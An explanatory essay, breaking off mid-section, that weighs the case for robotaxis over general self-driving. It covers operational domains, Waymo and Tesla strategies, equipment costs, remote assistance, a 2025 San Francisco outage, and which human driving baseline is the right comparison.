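# Why robotaxis may be easier to justify than general self-driving: human baselines, public trust and staged deployment

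## Robotaxis, general self-driving and the argument for starting with taxis

A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers on demand as part of a managed fleet. Companies run robotaxi services in some American and Chinese cities. No company yet offers general self-driving, which is the ability to drive without supervision on nearly any road, and in nearly any conditions, that a human driver would accept. Many people think taxis came first because a taxi service is easier to justify than a car that goes anywhere, and that this makes taxis a sensible place to start. Their argument rests on separate ideas about engineering, statistics, psychology and regulation, some of which have much better support than others.

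### What drives the car, and where

An automated driving system (ADS) consists of the sensors, computers and software that together do all of the driving while engaged. In *Regulating Robotaxis*, the legal scholars Walker Smith and Wansley (2026) describe two broad ways to build one. A modular ADS splits the work into stages. It locates the car, identifies nearby people and objects, predicts what they will do, plans a path, and turns the plan into steering and braking. An end-to-end ADS uses a single machine-learning model to turn sensor data into driving commands. Some companies combine the two approaches. Some use cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), while others use only cameras.

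Many cars on sale can steer and brake for themselves without having an ADS. SAE International, the engineering body whose terms the industry uses, sorts cars into levels by what the human still has to do. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, gives examples. At Level 2, which includes General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, the human supervises constantly. At Level 3, which is very rare, the car drives itself in set conditions, but someone must sit in the driver's seat and take over when the system signals. At Level 4, nobody needs to be ready to take over as long as the car stays within its set conditions. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4. A Level 5 car would drive itself in all conditions, and none exists.

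A higher automation level does not mean that a vehicle drives better or in more places. A shuttle that drives slowly around one parking lot with nobody at the controls could qualify as Level 4, while a Level 2 car may work on every highway in the country as long as its driver keeps watching the road.

These conditions, called the operational design domain (ODD), are the places, road types, speeds and weather for which the developers designed the ADS. Walker Smith and Wansley write that most American systems stay inside a geofence, a boundary on a digital map, in a few warm cities, though Beijing has both snow and robotaxis. Developers can also limit the ODD by road type. Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020 but began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Robotaxis can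 still encounter unexpected situations within carefully drawn limits. They have got stuck on a flooded road, made an illegal U-turn at a sobriety checkpoint and, in the case of one Baidu car in China, fallen into a construction pit.

### One trip in three kinds of car

A human driver would hardly think about a forty-mile trip from a downtown apartment to a friend's house on a rainy Friday evening. The trip starts with three miles of city streets, where a delivery truck is blocking a lane. It continues on a long stretch of freeway, where a road crew has closed another lane, and ends on a dark county road and a gravel driveway.

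A robotaxi company would probably decline this trip because the house lies outside its service area. It might take the same person three miles to the train station. On that trip, the ADS would have to handle the truck, the rain, the pedestrians and the search for a legal place to stop, all on streets where the company's cars drive every day. If the car cannot find a way around the truck, it can stop and request remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere give the ADS information or suggest a path but do not steer the car. If the rain turns into a flood, the company can suspend service. Its own crew cleans the sensors overnight.

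A personal automated car is a privately owned car with an ADS, which its owner uses where and when they choose. The systems carmakers have sold so far drive only part of a trip. Mercedes, for example, has offered an ADS for certain freeways in certain conditions. The owner would drive through town, hand over on the freeway, perhaps take the wheel back at a lane closure, and drive the last miles unaided. Robotaxis avoid the problem of these handovers because nobody expects the passenger to take over. A more ambitious private car could drive without a human ready to take over, but it would have to work wherever the owner lives, even if the owner hasn't cleaned its cameras.

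General self-driving means the whole forty miles, driveway included.

This comparison mixes two differences, the width of the ODD and who looks after the car. These can vary independently. A private car may have an ADS that works only on a few freeways, and a robotaxi fleet might one day cover a whole country. Walker Smith and Wansley point out that the technology of today's robotaxi companies could also go into cars that only their owners use. So when someone says that robotaxis are easier than general self-driving, it is worth asking whether the advantage comes from the narrow domain, from the company in charge, or from the fact that the passenger was never going to drive.

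### The service in late 2026

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, is by far the largest US operator. It says it gives more than half a million rides a week, up from the 400,000 it announced in February. An October count put it in 15 US cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*), while the company's own figure was 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Most are in the warm South and West, but the four additions Waymo announced in July included Denver, where it snows (Quartz, 2026). California accounted for about 357,000 rides a week in September, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), so most of the business is probably still in that state. Waymo has about 4,000 cars. It plans to have 20,000 by the end of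 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its main US rivals are Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, and the leading Chinese companies include Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in steps, the case for starting with taxis runs as follows.

1. A company can bound the driving task. It chooses the streets, speeds and weather, and its cars need to master only those.
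2. The right human baseline, meaning the human driving record with which to compare an ADS, is that of a hired driver. A robotaxi replaces a taxi or Uber driver, whereas a personal automated car replaces its owner, who will judge it against their own driving.
3. Riders already tolerate a hired driver's errors.
4. One operator can monitor, limit and stop its whole fleet.
5. Slow expansion produces evidence, trust and permission, and these make the next expansion easier.

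Therefore robotaxis are a more tractable target than general self-driving.

"Tractable" can mean at least four things here. A robotaxi may be easier to build, to show to be safe, to get people to use, or to get permitted. Success in one sense does not guarantee success in another. Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have, yet California took Waymo's driverless cars off freeways in November 2026.

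A robotaxi could be the easier goal in all four senses and still be a poor business, because none of them covers profit. Hong reports that Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and other businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars now have no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drive in California.

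### Who holds which premise

This form of the argument combines points from legal scholars, commentators and Waymo. Someone can accept one premise without accepting the rest.

The bounded task (premise 1) mainly supports the claim that robotaxis are easier to build. It also makes them easier to show safe, because the company has fewer conditions to test and can look up how human drivers fare on the same roads. Operators accept this premise in practice whenever they draw a geofence. Walker Smith and Wansley give a commercial reason to keep the geofence tight: a robotaxi earns money only with a passenger aboard, so a company will prefer dense districts, where the next rider is close by. They cite Brad Templeton, a longtime writer on self-driving cars, who argued in 2021 that rural places would probably wait a long time for robotaxis because they have so few customers. If Templeton is right,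 geofences may stay in place for commercial rather than engineering reasons, and a successful taxi service need not grow into general self-driving.

Choosing a hired driver as the baseline (premise 2) sets the safety standard that the ADS has to meet. Walker Smith and Wansley use such a baseline when they cite a study in which Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco was close to that of the city's ride-hailing drivers. They call the result encouraging but do not say that hired drivers are the only proper comparison. IIHS instead compared Waymo with human drivers in general.

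Riders' tolerance (premise 3) is about getting people to use the service. People get into strangers' cars every day, usually without knowing anything about the driver's record. Those drivers are human, however, so the argument needs the further assumption that riders will forgive an ADS what they forgive a person. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT's AgeLab, gives reason to doubt it. He told Sataua that people expect robots to be better than humans, and that a robotaxi service that wants to expand has to be "magnitudes safer". Reimer accepts human drivers as a reasonable starting point for measuring safety, so the disagreement is over how much safer than humans robotaxis should be. If Reimer is right, premise 2 also gives the argument much less support, because matching a hired driver would not be enough.

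Central control (premise 4) supports the claim that robotaxis are easier to get permitted and, to a lesser degree, the claim that they are easier to show safe. Walker Smith and Wansley argue for this premise at length. Every car in a company's fleet carries roughly the same ADS, so they write that all the cars have, in a sense, "the same driver". A regulator can deal with one company instead of millions of owners, and a company is better able to follow complicated rules. The company can also study the recording of a bad encounter and update the software in every car. But a flaw in the shared software is also present in every car.

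They also think the political advantage will not last, because new requirements become harder to impose once a technology is widespread and popular. This is in tension with premise 5, because if expansion does win the public over, it may also weaken regulators' control over the operator.

Slow expansion (premise 5) supports three of the senses: evidence helps to show safety, trust brings riders, and a good record helps with permits. Waymo (2026) endorsed this premise in February when it announced new service in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, describing a "market entry playbook" that leads with safety and tries to earn a community's trust. It followed the playbook in San Diego and Tampa. In July, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that the first driverless trips there would be for employees. Members of the public began riding in September, according to Waymo's *Welcoming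 our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026), and on October 14 Waymo announced in another *From the road* post (2026) that service in both cities was open to anyone with the app.

This may not count as slow. The October opening came only fourteen weeks after the July announcement. Later that month, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles across five existing areas within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). In the February announcement, its co-CEO, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company was on track for over one million rides a week by the end of 2026, nearly double what it was reporting in November. A company with targets like that and $5 billion of new debt has reasons to hurry, and premise 5 works only if Waymo resists them.

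The rival view is that companies should start with general self-driving. They would build a system that can handle nearly any road, sell it in ordinary cars under human supervision, and remove the supervision once the system is good enough. Tesla is the best-known company taking this approach. The British developer Wayve takes a partly similar one, using learned driving skills and only a basic map to handle situations its system has not encountered before.

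## Why a limited area and a managed fleet make the driving problem smaller

A developer that starts with one part of one city has to prepare for far fewer situations than one that starts with nearly every road in the country. Few people would dispute this part of premise 1. It is harder to say how much each limit reduces the work, and whether the reduction comes from the small area or from having a company look after the cars.

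### Roads, speeds and maps

A company that keeps its cars out of snow does not have to prepare its ADS for ice or for lane markings hidden by snow. Leaving out rural roads removes gravel, unlit bends and most encounters with deer. Because the company knows exactly which streets remain, its engineers can test the ADS at each awkward junction and school entrance, which would be impossible for every such place on a continent.

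Lower speeds make mistakes less harmful, so an ADS that made as many errors on slow streets as on a freeway would still hurt fewer people. A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, making it nearly seven times as high at 65 mph as at 25 mph. The car also covers about 95 feet per second at the higher speed, compared with 37 at the lower speed.

In California these limits are legally binding, and a company needs state approval to widen them. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger ODD for Waymo on November 21, 2025. Waymo then had to ask a second agency, the Public Utilities Commission, to approve an updated passenger safety plan.

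A small area also makes detailed maps practical. In the months before it opens in a new city, Waymo drives lidar-equipped cars down each street, according to Contrary Research, the research site of an investment firm. The resulting high-definition map lets a car locate itself even if GPS fails. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as another input alongside the sensors, a kind of memory. Because the map already shows the street's permanent features, the onboard computer can focus on what is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

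Such maps can improve a car that is able to drive without them. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, left out this possibility when he dismissed the maps in 2019. He argued that a car either needs the map and breaks down when the road changes, or doesn't need it, which makes the map a waste of time. Waymo's cars seem to benefit from maps without depending on them. Contrary Research reports that Waymo often tests its cars in unmapped places, although it doesn't carry paying passengers there.

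The fleet then keeps the map current. If a hundred Waymos use a street every day, the company has a hundred chances a day to notice that a lane has moved, whereas a county road might have only one personal automated car a week. Contrary Research cites an estimate that mapping costs several million dollars per city. Waymo's co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov told the journalist Timothy B. Lee that mapping was not a significant factor in where the company expands. In *Tesla's robotaxi strategy looks a lot like Waymo's*, published in Understanding AI in early 2025, Lee found this more convincing than Musk's view that detailed maps would cost too much to maintain nationwide.

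### What the sensors cost per mile

Equipment that would be too expensive for a family car may be affordable in a taxi, because a taxi drives much more. According to Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, a Waymo in 2019 might have carried more than $100,000 worth of sensors and computers, while Tesla's camera-based equipment added perhaps $2,000 to the cost of a car. Waymo's equipment has probably become cheaper since then.

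The example also needs daily mileages. Waymo had driven 220.6 million rider-only miles through March 2026 and 271.3 million through June. For a fleet of about 4,000 cars, the 50.7 million miles added in those three months work out to roughly 140 miles per car per day. The true figure was probably higher, since the fleet was likely smaller in the spring. The example assumes that a private car covers 30 miles a day, and it leaves out repairs, interest and the price of the car.

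| Car | Miles over its life | Cost per mile of $100,000 equipment | Cost per mile of $2,000 equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi, 140 miles a day for 5 years | 255,500 | $0.39 | $0.008 |
| Private car, 30 miles a day for 5 years | 54,750 | $1.83 | $0.037 |
| Private car, 30 miles a day for 12 years | 131,400 | $0.76 | $0.015 |

Over the same five years, the private owner pays nearly five times as much per mile for the equipment. But the average vehicle on American roads is over twelve years old, according to *Regulating Robotaxis*, and spreading the cost over twelve years cuts the gap to a factor of two. If nearly half of a robotaxi's miles have no passenger, as in California, its equipment costs about 75 cents per passenger mile, almost exactly what the private owner pays per mile over twelve years.

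So the taxi's cost advantage depends on keeping the cars busy, and on whether the electronics in a private car could last twelve years. Tesla's experience suggests they might not. The chips it put in cars from 2019 to 2023 can perform 144 trillion operations per second, and Musk now admits they are unlikely to be enough for unsupervised driving. The startup Tensor, which hopes to sell a fully self-driving car to private buyers, plans to equip each one to perform 8,000 trillion operations per second. Lee gives these figures in Understanding AI's *Why it might not make sense for you to own a self-driving car*.

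If the equipment costs $2,000, the expense hardly matters, because even an owner who spreads it over five years pays less than four cents a mile. Tesla's choice of cameras therefore suits its plan to sell self-driving to private owners.

### Upkeep, remote help and a place to stop

Tensor's prototype shows how much maintenance a fleet depot handles, because people who bought the car would have to accept something close to it. Where a Tesla has a front trunk, the Tensor has a water tank large enough to wash its sensors for months. Every few months the car might drive itself to a dealership for maintenance and sensor calibration, and owners would pay a monthly fee for service and support. Lee suspects that Tensor will insist on the visits, partly because a misaligned sensor could cause a crash and a lawsuit.

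Remote assistance is harder to transfer to private cars. Waymo has had a remote assistance team since 2018, according to Lee. One employee can serve many cars as long as requests are rare, but *Regulating Robotaxis* reports that in late 2023 robotaxis run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors, needed help every four to five miles. At that rate, a private car driving 30 miles a day would need help at least six times daily, and a carmaker with a million customers would have to answer at least six million requests a day. Newer systems probably need much less help, but the carmaker would still have to pay for the staff for as long as people kept their cars.

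Remote help also depends on the car being able to stop safely while an employee studies a picture, which may take twenty seconds. On a 25 mph street, a car that pulls over with its hazard lights on is usually just a nuisance, but one that stops in a freeway lane may get somebody killed. Low speeds therefore make both safe stopping and remote help easier, and a company that moves onto faster roads loses some of the benefit of all three.

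The operator can also update the software across its whole fleet. To prepare an update, Waymo's engineers can recreate a bad encounter in simulation, with traffic that reacts to the ADS. Waymo says that it simulates tens of billions of miles and uses a separate AI model to pick out poor driving from the recordings. Tesla sends updates to its customers' cars too, but a taxi operator can keep a car in the depot until the fix is ready, which a carmaker mostly can't do. This matters because fixes carry their own risks. Walker Smith and Wansley explain that a developer that discovers a danger can rush out an update that may introduce a new error, restrict or suspend the service, or leave the cars running and hope that nothing goes wrong.

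### Why private cars keep needing their drivers

A robotaxi service can decline trips outside its area, and the rider can take the train instead. Someone who has bought a self-driving car sees the same limit as a defect when the car they are still paying for can't drive itself out of town or in snow. Carmakers have mostly dealt with this by relying on a human driver for everything the software can't do, which creates other problems.

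At Level 2, the human has to watch constantly, and this gets harder as the system gets better. If a system makes a dangerous mistake every 50 miles, someone who drives 30 miles a day will see one every couple of days and stay wary. If it improves to one mistake every 5,000 miles, the same driver will go five or six months between mistakes. That is long enough for the driver to start looking at a phone, but the system is still nowhere near good enough to drive alone.

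Teslas using Autopilot crashed fatally into the sides of white trailers crossing Florida highways in 2016 and 2019. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, and the human was the only backup in each car. Miller reports that federal investigators found the cars' vision systems had failed to detect the trailers against a bright sky.

Product names may make the problem worse. Tesla still calls its more advanced Level 2 product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States. It renamed the product "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany objected that the old name was misleading, according to *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026).

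Level 3 lets the driver look away until the car signals them to take over. The driver must then look up, work out what the other cars are doing, find the problem and deal with it. At 65 mph, a ten-second warning gives them about 950 feet to do this. To give that warning, the ADS has to detect that it is approaching its limits ten seconds before it reaches them, and it has to keep driving safely until the driver is ready. It also needs a way to stop if the driver has fallen asleep. A system that did all this reliably would be close to Level 4 on that road, so the developer has to do most of the hard engineering for a car that still needs a driver.

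Few such products exist. California's DMV approved the Mercedes freeway system in June 2023, and BMW introduced one in Germany in 2024. General Motors announced in October 2025 that it planned to offer eyes-off driving from 2028.

A comparison with Level 3 cars suggests that the managed fleet matters to robotaxis at least as much as the map boundary. Level 3 cars have a narrow operational design domain (ODD), often narrower than a robotaxi's, but they have no depot or remote staff, and their human drivers have to stay ready to take over. If a narrow ODD were enough, Level 3 ought to have spread before robotaxis did. High prices and low speed limits may partly explain why it didn't.

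### Tesla's alternative

Tesla instead aimed for general self-driving from the start. Miller traces the reasoning to a company event in April 2019. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's senior director of AI, pointed out that people drive with their eyes and a brain, and that road builders design signs and signals for human eyes, so cameras and a good enough neural network should be enough. He called lidar a crutch that gives "a false sense of progress".

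Tesla would get its training data from customers' cars. When the system handled a type of situation badly, Tesla would gather similar examples from those cars, retrain the network on them and send the updated network back to the cars. By 2019 the company had collected over a billion miles of data from cars with Autopilot, while Waymo had about 10 million miles of automated driving.

There are good arguments for Tesla's general approach to self-driving. Unusual events cause much of the trouble in automated driving, and hundreds of thousands of cars on every kind of road will encounter more of them than a few thousand taxis in mostly warm cities. Software that doesn't rely on a detailed map should be cheap to extend to new cities. People also already buy Teslas, so nobody has to persuade the public to change how it travels.

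The main technical doubt about Tesla's system concerns its cameras, which work poorly in glare and darkness. In October 2024 federal regulators opened an investigation into the system after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. Waymo also objects that improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone is "a false summit". It argues that human supervisors step in before anyone can learn how the automated system would have handled a difficult situation. Waymo has an obvious interest in saying so, but it has a point. If the driver brakes early at a confusing junction, Tesla may never find out whether the car would have stopped.

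Tesla's own taxi service has been cautious. It began in Austin in June 2025 with ordinary Model Y cars, a geofence, and an employee in the passenger seat to monitor the driving. A Bay Area service followed in late July. By October 2026 Tesla was operating in six US metropolitan areas, mostly in small zones and on low-speed routes that largely avoid highways (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). The Bay Area cars still had safety drivers, which Lambert attributes to Tesla's unwillingness to give the California DMV the data it requires for anything above Level 2. Tesla put its total at nearly 2 million unsupervised miles, less than 1% of Waymo's.

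Unsupervised driving has not reached private owners. On Tesla's October 2026 earnings call, its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, gave the second quarter of 2027 as the new target. Even then, as he described it, owners would add their cars to Tesla's managed fleet, and the cars would drive unsupervised only where Tesla's robotaxis already operate.

People with older Teslas may have to wait longer. In January 2025, Musk said that upgrading the 2019–2023 chips would be "painful and difficult", but that Tesla would do it. On its October 2026 earnings call, the company skipped a popular shareholder question about those upgrades, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026). The same day, Tesla said it might deliver the Cybercab, its robotaxi without a steering wheel, to customers before the end of 2026. *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car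 with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) reports that those buyers would not yet be able to use it.

### Are the two strategies converging?

Lee predicted much of this. Tesla's admirers had long mocked Waymo for working only in a few places and relying on remote staff. In early 2025, before Tesla had launched a robotaxi service, Lee noted that the company was planning a geofenced service in one city, had advertised for people to operate its robotaxis remotely, and had conceded that its older cars needed new hardware. Musk responded to this kind of criticism on an earnings call, saying that Tesla had "a generalized AI solution" that would work beyond Austin and was starting small only to be careful.

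By September 2025, Lee was arguing in Understanding AI's *Tesla is (still) following in Waymo's footsteps* that a robotaxi service takes years to scale up. That December, Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* extended the argument to software. Tesla had replaced its older, hand-engineered code with a single network trained end to end. Waymo had just revealed that it also trains its system end to end, though many people imagined it still ran on handwritten rules.

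Waymo's version has three parts. One combines camera, lidar and radar data to locate each object quickly and precisely. Another, built with Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a police officer waving traffic around a wreck. The third uses the results from both to choose what the car should do. During training, the error signal from a bad choice passes back through all three.

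Waymo still differs in using lidar and detailed maps. It also keeps the parts of its software separate so that engineers can test each one, and an additional safety layer checks every path the ADS proposes against physical limits and traffic law. Lee thinks both companies exaggerate the contrast in architecture, and suspects that Tesla's and Wayve's systems are more modular than their marketing suggests.

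The companies have converged most in how they run their services. Lee attributes slow growth to the work of entering a city, which includes getting permits, building depots, hiring staff and training firefighters and police. This can take a year or more however good the software is, so Tesla's small zones aren't evidence that its software can't generalize. But Tesla has strong reasons to skip the limited area and the managed fleet, and it has so far been unable to do without them. It plans to keep private cars inside the same boundaries when it adds them to the service.

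### Hard streets and human helpers

One difficulty for Premise 1 is that the places where taxis make money are among the hardest places to drive. Carmakers put their Level 3 systems on freeways partly because freeways have no crosswalks, cyclists or oncoming traffic. A robotaxi works downtown, among delivery vans and people leaving bars, and has to stop wherever a passenger is waiting. Waymo's cars have received tickets for stopping in prohibited places. A geofence reduces the variety of roads a car must handle, but it may well increase the number of difficult situations per mile.

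A boundary also doesn't keep out strange events. ByteByteGo repeats an example from Waymo in which a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes are physically clear. Based on geometry alone, the car could drive straight past, but any sensible person would turn around. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that as Waymo put more cars into its 15 US cities, they kept running into situations they weren't prepared for. This qualifies premise 1, because the bounded task is smaller than general driving but still isn't easy, and it grows with every city the company adds. The better defense of city taxi work is that the cars drive slowly, so mistakes do less damage and the cars can usually stop.

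Another complaint is that remote staff make the cars less autonomous than they look. That depends on what the staff do. A Waymo employee who confirms that a traffic light is out has not driven the car. Baidu, however, has used remote driving when needed to operate its cars on freeways, according to *Regulating Robotaxis*, and the complaint has more force there. Passengers may not care, provided the ride is safe. The staff matter much more when robotaxis are used as evidence for general self-driving, because a car that works well with remote support may not work well without it.

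### When every car has the same problem

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Many of Waymo's cars blocked streets. Fortune (2025) described videos in which some cars stopped before dark intersections with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle and human drivers had to swerve around them.

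Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains how this happened. The ADS correctly treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But sometimes a car also sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution Waymo had introduced when its fleet was smaller. With so many signals out, the requests piled up faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to the depots in waves. It then updated the whole fleet to give the cars information about outages and let them cross more decisively.

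Remote assistance is cheap because cars normally need help at different times, but a citywide event can quickly overwhelm it. In a hypothetical fleet of a thousand cars, if each request takes 30 seconds, one employee can handle 120 an hour. If each car needs help once an hour, about eight employees are enough. If a power cut makes every car ask for help every five minutes, the company suddenly needs a hundred.

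Human drivers also make mistakes at dark intersections, but their mistakes vary from driver to driver. Among a thousand drivers who each have a 1% chance of freezing, about ten will freeze. A thousand cars running the same software may nearly all get through or nearly all get stuck, even if they perform better than human drivers on average over a year. Crash rates per mile do not capture the risk of many cars failing at once.

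Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings, who both study automated vehicle safety, told Reuters that operators should face extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size (*Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2025). "If this had been an earthquake, it would have been a problem," Koopman said of the outage. The proposal makes sense because fifty cars with the same flaw would hardly have affected the city's traffic.

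Private cars can also share a software flaw, but at Level 2 each has a driver who can take over when the software stalls, and the cars are less likely to gather in the same few neighborhoods. The power cut is therefore evidence both for and against the engineering half of premise 4. Waymo could park its whole fleet and change the software in every car within days, but it had to do so because all of the cars had the same weakness.

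### Waymo's plans for personal cars

Waymo's Dolgov has described a "path of convergence" between robotaxis and personal cars, according to Briefly's *Waymo co-CEO says company's robotaxi tech will eventually be in personal cars*. The reasoning is partly about population density. In The American Bazaar (2026), Dolgov says that the technology "is solved", but that it probably makes no sense to keep taxis on standby in remote areas, where people would need their own cars.

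Waymo's most concrete partnership so far, with Toyota, is still for taxis. The preliminary agreement they signed in April 2025 included personal cars. In October 2026, Toyota (2026) announced that it would build a version of its electric bZ4X for Waymo at a plant in Japan, with the hardware installed on site. Testing and validation of that fleet will begin in Japan in 2027, and Britain and other markets will follow in later years. The companies would only "continue to explore" the technology for personally owned Toyotas. They gave no date or price, and did not say whether such a car would need a driver.

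Robotaxi software looks like a stage on the way to the personal automated car. An ADS that can handle downtown San Francisco has most of the skills that a private owner would want, and factory-built hardware should bring the price down. The service around the software transfers less well. An owner would need someone to calibrate the sensors and answer the car's requests for help, and would expect the car to work on roads that no fleet had recently mapped. Tensor would handle this with dealership visits and a monthly fee, and Tesla would enroll the owner's car in its taxi network. Under either plan, the private car becomes more like part of a managed fleet. That may work well in a suburb of Phoenix, but it may work less well for the rural drivers Dolgov has in mind, who live where Waymo's taxis have driven least.

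## Which human driver a robotaxi should be compared with

An ADS that crashes half as often as the average driver may still crash more often than a careful one. Premise 2 compares a robotaxi with a hired driver and a personal automated car with its owner. This makes robotaxis easier to justify only if hired drivers are an easier standard to meet than car owners. It is fairly clear that a taxi passenger's alternative is usually a hired driver, but much less clear how safely hired drivers drive, because hardly anyone has measured it.

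### Six human baselines

People who say that an ADS is safer than "a human driver" could mean any of several humans.

| Human baseline | Question it answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers in the same area | Do robotaxis crash less than the traffic around them? | Includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers |
| Ride-hail drivers | Is a robotaxi safer than the Uber it replaces? | Very little public data |
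| An unimpaired driver with eyes on the conflict (NIEON) | Would an alert person have avoided this crash? | Nobody knows how many miles people drive in this state |
| Drivers of the newest cars | Does the ADS still do better when the humans also have modern cars? | People who buy new cars may drive differently |
| A careful and competent driver | Does the ADS drive as well as the law expects people to? | The standard has no crash rate attached |
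| The rider's own driving | Would I be safer driving myself? | Hardly anyone knows their own crash rate |

Waymo's Safety Impact hub, a web page where the company publishes crash data and methods, compares its robotaxis with all local drivers. Waymo chose this comparison because it measures the effect on the status quo, which researchers also wanted to measure when electronic stability control and automatic braking were new. Public data are also available for this comparison, since police record crashes and government agencies estimate how far people drive.

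When Waymo tests how well its ADS avoids collisions, it also uses a harder standard, a driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict" (NIEON). A conflict is a situation that will end in a crash unless somebody reacts. The comparison shows whether an alert person would have reacted in time, but it may not show whether a good driver would have slowed down earlier and avoided the conflict.

The newest-car baseline accounts for robotaxis being modern vehicles. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million Waymo miles with those of all insured drivers and of people driving 2018–2021 models. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims per mile than the whole group and 90% fewer than the newer cars. Those percentages imply that the newer cars had about 20% fewer injury claims per mile than the whole group, so this baseline is only somewhat harder to beat.

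Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British law already defines careless driving in almost the same words, as driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver. The principles must also aim to make the roads safer overall, so the Act combines a standard for the individual vehicle with something like Waymo's status-quo question.

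Automated vehicle safety researcher Philip Koopman and his colleagues have proposed a similar test for legal liability. A company would not be liable if its car had done what an attentive, unimpaired "reasonable human driver" would have done to reduce the risk. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, thought it unclear how anyone would apply this test in practice.

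Car owners would most naturally compare a self-driving car with their own driving, but that baseline is the hardest to measure. American drivers have about 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles, so someone who drives 30 miles a day can expect one roughly every 28 years. A driver who crashes twice as often as average still has nearly an even chance of going a decade without one. Most people believe they drive better than average, and owners who are wrong about this have little evidence from which to learn otherwise.

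The same ADS will also drive more safely than some owners and less safely than others. If it has two crashes per million miles, a reckless driver who has six would be safer using it, but a cautious driver who has one would not. A carmaker therefore can't justify the system to both of them by citing an average.

### Who would otherwise have driven

Someone who orders a taxi has usually decided not to drive, perhaps because they have been drinking or don't own a car. If no robotaxi is available, they will probably take an Uber, so they need to know whether the robotaxi is at least as safe as the Uber, not whether it drives better than they do. Someone who buys a personal automated car, however, would otherwise have been driving, and gives up control that they had.

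The New York advocacy group Open Plans makes the same point against Waymo. Its *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* (July 2026) presents a report, written with a research program at Hunter College, that objects to Waymo comparing its robotaxis with the average driver.

This is a good objection to Waymo's choice even on Waymo's own terms. Robotaxis change the status quo by replacing particular trips. If nearly all of those trips would have been in Ubers, a comparison with all local drivers doesn't measure the change. It would if robotaxis replaced a representative sample of all local driving. Waymo does want to get people out of their personal cars, according to Anthony Perez, its policy manager for the northeastern US (Streetsblog, 2026).

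Robotaxis face a harder test if they replace private cars, because taxis also drive without passengers. Open Plans found that Waymo drives 1.71 miles in California for each mile with a passenger, while Ubers and Lyfts in New York drive 1.49. A car owner drives about one mile for each mile of the trip, ignoring the search for parking. On these figures, to keep the number of crashes the same, a robotaxi needs a crash rate per mile about 13% below an Uber's if it replaces the Uber, and about 42% below a car owner's if it replaces a private car.

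An opinion article in City Journal defending Waymo objects that a dense place like Manhattan would have fewer empty miles than California. Open Plans expects more, because the cars would have nowhere to park between rides. Either way, the empty miles give some support to premise 2, because hired drivers already cover a lot of miles without passengers, so replacing them adds less traffic than replacing people who drive their own cars. A robotaxi ride that replaces a train journey or a walk adds more traffic than either, because all of its driving is new.

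### Two measurements of ride-hail drivers

Researchers have directly measured the crash rate of ride-hail drivers in San Francisco at least twice. Both measurements are now old, and they look very inconsistent with each other.

The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI), Virginia Tech, General Motors and GM's robotaxi subsidiary, Cruise, studied about 5.6 million miles of driving between 2016 and 2018. UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* explains that they did not use public records because national crash data leave out most minor crashes, and mileage data don't show how much driving takes place on streets like those where Cruise operated.

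So the researchers put recording equipment in cars that people drove for ride-hailing. Most belonged to Maven, another GM subsidiary. The study covered the whole city except some faster roads, such as those with limits above 35 mph. Michigan had a large fleet, and Virginia Tech had a smaller one with more precise instruments. Some cars were in both fleets, so the team could check how many crashes each detection method missed.

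Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* reports one crash every 15,414 miles, or 64.9 per million miles. That is higher than the rate in either fleet (36.2 in Michigan's and 50.5 in Virginia Tech's) because Cruise's statistical model added an estimate of missed crashes. Chen and Shladover thought the model might have counted some crashes twice when the two sets of records didn't quite match. They also found it unclear how the team had decided which crashes took place inside the San Francisco area, and noted that the paper used the higher of two possible rates.

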